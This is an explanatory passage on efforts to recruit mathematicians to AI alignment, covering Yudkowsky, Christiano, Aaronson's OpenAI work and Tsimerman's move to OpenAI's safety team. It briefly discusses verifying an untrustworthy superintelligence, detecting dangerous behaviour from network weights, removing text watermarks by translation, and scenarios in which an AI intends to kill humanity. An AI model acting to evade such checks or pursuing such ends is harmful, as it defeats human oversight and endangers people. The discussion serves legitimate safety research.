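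Even if the ability alignment needs is rare, the case for paying top mathematicians depends on how strongly that ability correlates with mathematical ability. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has it. If the two abilities are unrelated, 100 top mathematicians would include an average of 0.001 people who have it, and paying them would almost certainly find no one. If top mathematicians are a thousand times more likely than other people to have it, the same 100 would include one on average. At $5 million each, paying all 100 would cost $500 million, or about 1 per cent of effective altruism's estimated funds. Yudkowsky's concession implies some connection between the two abilities, but he didn't estimate its size.

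Two forum users argued about whether mathematical talent would transfer to alignment. The sceptic thought that alignment takes a separate skill, finding one's way in an unfamiliar domain and recognising early which ideas are real insights. The sceptic said that mathematicians explore a known domain, and that political forecasting in times of change might come closer to measuring this skill. The supporter answered that the most famous mathematicians are famous because they created new domains, whereas forecasters mostly combine data and expert opinion. The supporter also thought that alignment research is very close to existing mathematics and theoretical computer science, and cited the supposed thousandfold gap between the best researchers and average ones.

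The sceptic accepted that people differ that much in mathematics but thought they differ just as much in the other skill, so a huge lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the other. Later the sceptic conceded that a genius for inventing new mathematics may be quite highly correlated with being a great alignment researcher, but still objected that people probably can't use that potential after a whole career in pure mathematics. The sceptic had looked up Tao's age only during the exchange, and said it changed how promising the proposal seemed.

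That moved the disagreement from talent to age, and there is little evidence on age. Simonton found that the average quality of scientists' work holds up as they get older, but most scientists stay in their field, so his finding is weak evidence about a mathematician who changes field at 46.

The supporter also found it laughable that a group of safety researchers might try Tao out and decide he was not a good fit. The sceptic replied that English professors could tell whether Tao had a talent for writing, even though he far outclasses them in mathematics. The comparison is fair only if alignment has judges as reliable as English professors, and Yudkowsky thought it had hardly any such judges.

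### Who can judge the work

In item 38 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety could not recognise real progress if it happened. He predicted that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, but gave no example of money wasted like this. Forum users have repeated a secondhand claim that funders already tried paying academics and got useless research. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives eight team members' views on each of Yudkowsky's items. The only comment on the item about geniuses is "Not sure (what have we tried?)".

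If Yudkowsky is the only competent judge, his argument excludes far more people than Fields medallists. Donors could not assess MIRI's own staff or the talented people in their twenties for whom he made an exception. He went further in item 39, writing that he found it hard to expect real alignment work from anyone who had waited for someone else to supply a persuasive argument. He valued the ability to notice fatal difficulties unprompted, and said he did not know how to train it in others. But recruiters find people by persuading them, so item 39, taken literally, rules out recruiting at any age, including MIRI's 2012 plan.

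Yudkowsky had some experience to support this view. He wrote that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and had failed. This is evidence that MIRI failed to find or train a replacement, but not evidence about established mathematicians, because the 2013 workshops drew mostly on unpublished researchers under 30.

Most of the DeepMind respondents disagreed with item 39. One called it "wild" to suppose that only people who came up with all the arguments themselves could make progress, and thought every existing research field contradicted the idea. A commenter on Christiano's reply made the same point about climate change, where nobody expects researchers to have discovered the problem independently.

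Christiano also saw little reason to defer to Yudkowsky on how research works. He thought MIRI probably could not solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely, and recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. He added that an ARC report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them were not on it. Christiano was judging his own organisation's work, but readers could compare the two documents.

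Four years later, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reviewed Yudkowsky's list item by item and concluded that Christiano's predictions had matched events better than Yudkowsky's. A commenter replied that the gap between the two was not huge. The post did not grade the item about geniuses because its writer did not work in the field. Christiano's better record is a reason not to make Yudkowsky the sole judge of alignment work, but it doesn't show that mathematicians would do the work well.

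These objections do not refute a more modest version of the argument. Christiano agreed that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards the most tractable problems. Researchers in other fields often pick problems that existing methods can almost solve, whereas people work on alignment because it matters, and nobody has established that it can be solved. A newcomer would therefore need advice on what to work on. As the forum sceptic pointed out, only competent researchers can give that advice or evaluate a trial project, and they have little time. On this view, a funder could afford Tao's fee and still have too few people to work with him.

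### Paying after the results

Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for a different use of the money. Funders could credibly promise large sums to anyone who produced good alignment work, and decide separately whether to give advances to promising people. The promised rewards would not require funders to guess who had the rare ability, and an unknown researcher could win one as easily as a Fields medallist.

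Professors with secure salaries could afford to work for a prize that might never come, but graduate students could not. Two LessWrong readers were already working on this problem. One, from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, wanted investors to pay researchers up front in return for a share of any later prize. The other belonged to a team building a similar system of "impact certificates", with a grant made through the FTX Future Fund a few months before FTX collapsed.

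Even then, someone has to judge which work was good, and Yudkowsky had just written that funders can't. Waiting helps somewhat, because other researchers may build on a result or find a mistake in it. But if the decisive test is the first AI able to kill everyone, funders can't wait for its outcome before they pay.

### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

While forum users were debating Tao, OpenAI hired Scott Aaronson, who was much like the people Yudkowsky had described. Aaronson was a 41-year-old theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent most of his career studying what quantum computers can and cannot do. In *OpenAI!* (Aaronson, 2022), he announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on AI safety at the company. The leave lasted two years.

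It began when readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that money was not the main thing. He needed a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on subjects just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

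Aaronson's history partly fits Yudkowsky's account of how geniuses choose their fields. He had known of Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005 but kept his distance, and he admitted waiting until systems such as GPT-3 made the subject respectable. He defended the delay by saying he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. In *Openness on OpenAI* (Aaronson, 2024), he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject "a huge mistake".

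OpenAI asked Aaronson what computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, could contribute to alignment. The team was most excited about using it to check a powerful AI's work. A theorem called IP = PSPACE shows how a weak verifier can question an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover and almost certainly catch any lie about a very large class of mathematical problems. The team hoped a person might be able to question a superintelligence in a similar way. But the theorem applies only to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to express "this AI will be nice" as one. Aaronson suggested working out how to do so was perhaps 90 per cent of the problem.

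Aaronson's best-known result at OpenAI was a way to watermark text. A language model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and a program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In his scheme, a secret key and the preceding text produce a random-looking number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p). A token with probability p is still picked with probability p, so the quality of the writing does not suffer. But the picked tokens tend to have values of r close to 1, and anyone with the key can recompute those values and detect the pattern.

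OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly for fear that customers would move to a competitor. Google DeepMind put a very similar method into its Gemini models but has given few people access to the detector. A student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program. Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment objected that they wanted to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not to stop undergraduates from cheating. He replied that watermarking raises the more general question of whether one can mark an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable. Still, a watermark doesn't make an AI pursue what its makers intend.

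By the time Aaronson's leave was ending, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, had both resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up their team. Aaronson returned to Texas, where a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds a group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In February 2026 he hosted Nate Soares, whom MIRI had recruited in 2013, for a talk at the university (Aaronson, 2026).

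One of the group's results concerns a conjecture by Christiano about neural networks that turn each string of 2n bits into n numbers. If such a network's weights are random, and each output is as likely to be negative as positive, a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should do this. A network in which no input does it would be an enormous coincidence unless its weights had some special structure. Christiano conjectured that there is always a short, checkable proof that distinguishes such a network from a random one. If so, researchers would have more reason to hope that they can learn from a network's weights that it will never do something terrible.

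The calculation breaks down if a random network gives nearly the same output for every input. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out when this happens in networks exponentially wider than they are deep. Outputs for different inputs become nearly unrelated only if the function that each artificial neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The average isn't zero for ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, but subtracting the right constant makes it zero. The result shows for which networks Christiano's conjecture makes sense, but it doesn't settle the conjecture, which Aaronson doubts.

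In October 2025 Aaronson reviewed his progress in a talk, published as *Theory and AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2025). After a few years he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could do for alignment, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly might. He thought almost all the field's recent progress had come from trying things out to see what worked.

Yudkowsky's prediction holds up fairly well here, since Aaronson, by his own account, has not made a breakthrough. Yudkowsky's reasons hold up less well. He expected newcomers not to know where the real difficulties are, but Aaronson identified the main one, which is to state mathematically what people want from an AI. Muehlhauser had pointed to the same difficulty in 2013. Aaronson lacked a supply of problems that someone had already put in mathematical form. In a 2024 comment he wrote that requests to formalize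 something were "a dime a dozen", while conjectures ready to prove or disprove were much rarer. His group now operates like a consulting firm, inviting alignment researchers to send it problems.

Christiano made the same move earlier in life. He had been one of Aaronson's best undergraduates at MIT. He worked on AI safety part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing, then left that field for AI safety. Aaronson credited him with bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety and said he was following in his student's footsteps. Christiano's career is close to the exception Yudkowsky allowed for gifted people who start young and care about the problem. ARC recruits similarly, offering ten-week visits to people with a strong mathematical background, especially graduate students and postdocs, and hiring some of those who fit well.

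## MIRI's loss of hope in research, and a Fields medallist's move to AI safety (2022–2026)

While ARC was inviting young mathematicians to work on alignment, MIRI was losing hope that such research could succeed in time. In 2017 it had shifted its main effort from the mathematics of its early workshops to more engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and supported both lines of research on a smaller scale.

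Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in 2023 and explained a new strategy early the next year. He thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now aim first for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI would continue its alignment research, but would probably put policy and public communication first.

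GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some at MIRI more than they expected. In autumn 2023 most of its researchers answered a poll about when AI would match people at most tasks, and the median answer was nine years. The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest AI systems, and the article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Bourgon later attended a US Senate forum, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to.

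One of his colleagues disagreed. He or she thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and wanted to hire more people for experiments that might convince regulators and AI companies. An outside reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

Some of MIRI's reasons for its new strategy weaken the case for recruiting mathematicians more than others. If alignment research is merely too slow, more researchers would help, and $10 million for Tao might still be worth spending. But Bourgon also thought that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming away the main difficulties. If newcomers do the same, adding more of them will achieve little, however long they have. Soares and Yudkowsky even thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at all at its present level of cognitive ability. If they are right,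 even a Fields medallist with decades to work on it would probably fail.

### A halt, then smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement on the book's website, explains what they would do after a halt. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers' confidence in a solution is poor evidence that it works. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. As Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin*, such a mistake with superintelligence may leave nobody to correct it.

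Yudkowsky and Soares's model of a better researcher is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might catch themselves rationalizing and stop expecting unworkable ideas to work. They therefore favour intelligence augmentation, which means using biology or technology to raise human cognitive ability. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the book's website, points to work on repeatedly selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains, and connecting brains to computers.

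Yudkowsky and Soares prefer augmenting people to asking AI to solve alignment, because an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Augmented people would have the same kind of brain and the same basic motives as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a group might still try to seize power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

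The plan's weak point is its assumption that more intelligent people judge their own ideas better. Isaac Newton was exceptionally intelligent, but he spent years on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and Bourgon reported that people at MIRI differ in how much hope they have for it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, makes a more general argument for augmentation in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He thinks making people less intelligent obviously wouldn't lower the risk of extinction. It would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably help. But more intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen describes Yudkowsky's plan as assuming that someone has already delayed AI.

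The delay would have to be long, because a child from an enhanced embryo would need about twenty years to become a researcher, more than twice the nine years in MIRI's poll. Yudkowsky and Soares add that augmented researchers might then need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not do it in a race against AI companies. They conclude that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division cannot be allowed to exist. They are happy to work with people who dislike augmentation but support a halt. In late 2026, MIRI's first priority is still a worldwide halt, and it considers augmentation the most promising of several things to try afterwards.

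In 2012 Muehlhauser thought almost nobody was good enough for MIRI's team, and he proposed training people to that level. Yudkowsky and Soares now want to use biotechnology to produce such people. On their website, they appeal to biologists, funders, policymakers and "skilled generalists", so a mathematician would have to apply as a generalist.

### Jacob Tsimerman joins OpenAI

On 23 July 2026 the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman received the Fields Medal in Philadelphia and told a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told the reporter who wrote Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that, since he had some publicity, he was trying to direct people into AI safety as much as he could.

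Tsimerman was 38 and a professor at the University of Toronto. At 16 he had earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2021 he and two colleagues completed the proof of the André–Oort conjecture, a central problem linking arithmetic and geometry. Muehlhauser would have wanted to recruit him at 20, and by 2026 Tsimerman was a clear example of what Yudkowsky called a legible genius.

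His concern about AI came before the medal, and before AI could do research mathematics. He wrote about human extinction in 2025, when AI systems had only just caught up with the best high-school students in mathematics contests. His co-author was Andrew Critch, who had extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing resources. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to answer people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how. They divided the possibilities into five:

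- nobody intends to kill, and people die as a side effect
- a state intends to kill
- an institution, such as a company, intends to kill
- an individual or small group intends to kill
- an AI intends to kill

In their story about the unintended case, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farms because machines are better customers than people, and most of humanity starves. In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and each counterattack crosses another line until almost everyone is dead. The drones do what their makers programmed them to do, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent this outcome. Critch and Tsimerman proposed no remedies, because any remedy gives somebody the power to prevent such events, and they considered who should have that power a political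 question beyond their paper.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Tsimerman was one of the nine mathematicians who checked the result. He said he had tried the same idea and given up because it was taking too long. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he said he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he could not be sure they would have careers.

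Money alone is a poor explanation for his move. As a graduate student he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for an investment company, then chose mathematics because he preferred long, open-ended projects. Pay may still have made the decision easier. Huxiu puts senior scientists' pay at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. But by 2026 he was already interested in the problem, and Yudkowsky's advisers had said money couldn't create that interest.

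Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that he chose a company because he thought it the best place to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026). The move may not be permanent. Cohen (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*'s *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, describes it as a leave from Toronto, like the one Aaronson took from Texas. Theories of Everything (2026), a podcast that interviewed Tsimerman ten days after the ceremony, also calls it temporary and says he is grieving over it.

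Tsimerman wants to understand how groups of AI agents behave, and to prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He told Quanta that the stakes require "a very high level of assurance", which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from mathematics in 2013. He still faces the difficulty that Aaronson met, since a proof of safety needs a precise definition of safety. Tsimerman acknowledges this at the start of the abstract for his Heidelberg Laureate Forum talk, *AI Safety and Mathematics*, where he asks what it means for an AI system to be safe.

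Tsimerman's training also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's idea that such people depend on quick feedback. Peter Sarnak, his doctoral adviser at Princeton, gave him one extremely hard problem after another because he wanted him to learn what makes a hard problem hard. When Tsimerman returned after months with nothing, Sarnak would say "Great" and give him the next. That is good preparation for a subject with few successes, although in mathematics Tsimerman always had Sarnak to tell him which failures were instructive.

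Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that the move drew harsh criticism. An acquaintance wrote online that Tsimerman likes to try new things and might be bored with the technicalities of AI safety within two years. By December 2026 he had been at OpenAI for four months at most, too short to judge whether his mathematical ability carries over to AI safety.

He agrees with MIRI more than his choice of employer suggests. He welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development, much like MIRI's off switch. But Yudkowsky and Soares want OpenAI, the company he joined, to close. They also think that nobody can do this work safely under the pressure of a race, and he will be under that pressure there.

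### Mathematics after AI's proofs

In 2021 an offer to Tao would have competed with a career at its height in a secure profession. Five years later the profession looked much less secure. In July 2026, two months after the unit distance result, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems.

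Opinion lagged behind AI's progress in mathematics. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, recalls mathematicians saying only seven weeks earlier that AI could carry out ideas but not choose a direction. In August, Schneier on Security's post *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. Its examples included Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November.

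Many of the 20 or so mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI in July were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, another of that year's medallists, expected people to supply new theories and ideas while AI filled in technical details. Several thought AI would be bad at inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would solve contest problems but never do research. Daniel Litt, his colleague at Toronto, imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and guides to explain them, and thought mathematicians would be thrilled to work there. The library would need people who want to understand existing proofs, but universities now mostly hire people to find new ones.

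Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that early-career mathematicians are generally the most anxious, because they are less established. Muehlhauser and ARC most wanted to recruit people in this group, and a secure academic career is now a weaker reason for them to refuse.

AI that can prove theorems also changes the work that recruited mathematicians would do. MIRI once hoped to give mathematicians precisely stated problems, but it may soon be quicker to give those problems to an AI. People would still need to turn vague worries about AI into the right mathematical statements, the step where Muehlhauser thought mistakes were most dangerous.

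### What to ask of mathematicians

In the summer of 2026, an academic mathematician described the mood among colleagues in a LessWrong post, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026). A year earlier, colleagues had stared in disbelief when the poster tried to explain Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Now they still stared, but then asked what they should do. The poster also wrote that some of the best were leaving for OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of extinction.

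The poster mainly wanted them to stay away from the AI companies, and thought this was a far easier request than asking them to work on alignment. Personal conversations had persuaded about 20 people that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5 per cent. The poster doubted that this would work on strangers, because it relied on trust and sometimes on being forceful. Tsimerman's case suggests that convincing people of the danger may not keep them away from the companies. He had thought about extinction long enough to write a paper on it, and he went to OpenAI because of the danger.

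Other readers wanted to give mathematicians something to do. One asked whether MIRI's old strategy of attracting them with neat problems had ever accomplished anything. Another thought most of the problems in MIRI's tradition were either too vague or too hard. The tiling problem requires proofs about arbitrary programs, which vary so much that little can be proved about them in general. Other problems concern what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and someone must first decide philosophically what would count as a good answer. A working mathematician in the thread agreed.

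Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, has tried to supply better problems. In a Cambridge talk titled *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2024) presented research directions that might help align future systems. In the 2026 thread he announced a public collection of open problems under the same name. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of them while he was writing a survey for mathematicians, and he organized them into eight research agendas open to anyone. Aaronson had complained that problems ready to prove or disprove were scarce. Levine has shown that AI can produce them in bulk, but someone still has to determine which ones matter for alignment.

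The mathematician alkjash argues for recruiting large numbers of mathematicians into AI safety, in an essay that LessWrong automatically rejected because two AI models helped write it. Alkjash sees AI safety as a network of problems, from moral philosophy to monitoring computer chips during a pause in AI development, so it can absorb many kinds of people. Alkjash also expects that as AI takes over routine calculation, people will contribute mostly by choosing good questions, and thinks nobody has better taste in questions than mathematicians.

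One of alkjash's examples uses Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's code, and that each cooperates exactly when the system T proves that the other will. Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If T proves φ, each program has the proof it needs, so both cooperate. T can follow this reasoning, which gives:

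T ⊢ □φ → φ

By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ φ. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate, even if they play only once. The same theorem had kept MIRI's imagined AI from trusting its successor. The result is elegant, but it bears on Tsimerman's interest in groups of agents only if real AI systems become transparent enough to prove things about one another.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that such invitations can work. In an exchange in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he called alignment less a mathematical problem than a philosophical and conceptual one, and wrote that "I don't think you can feasibly point people at the parts" that matter. He thinks the work requires people to keep large questions open for years while making cumulative progress, and hardly anyone seems inclined to do that. He guessed that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would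 not come close to a solution. He also made fun of himself for sounding like the only genius who understood the problem, and acknowledged that he might be deluded.

His examples of the right temperament were two mathematicians, Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, both known for rebuilding the foundations of their subjects. So he thinks some mathematicians have the ability, but that a recruiter cannot produce it by describing the problem. If he is right, a better list of problems won't help. He suggested that mathematicians work on human intelligence amplification instead, and invited them to write to him. A commenter with similar views thought mathematicians might like the idea because they know how much people differ in ability. When this commenter asked another participant to consider working on it, the participant declined on principle to answer.

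The British government has taken the opposite approach with its Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the winners from more than 800 applicants in 42 countries, although Yudkowsky thought almost nobody could make such choices. Governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, have put £27 million into the project, enough to hire about seven of Yudkowsky's "legible geniuses" at $5 million each. The winners work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and the project funds them to apply their existing tools to alignment. An economist can go on designing incentives, for example, and a physicist can study how AI training settles on a solution.
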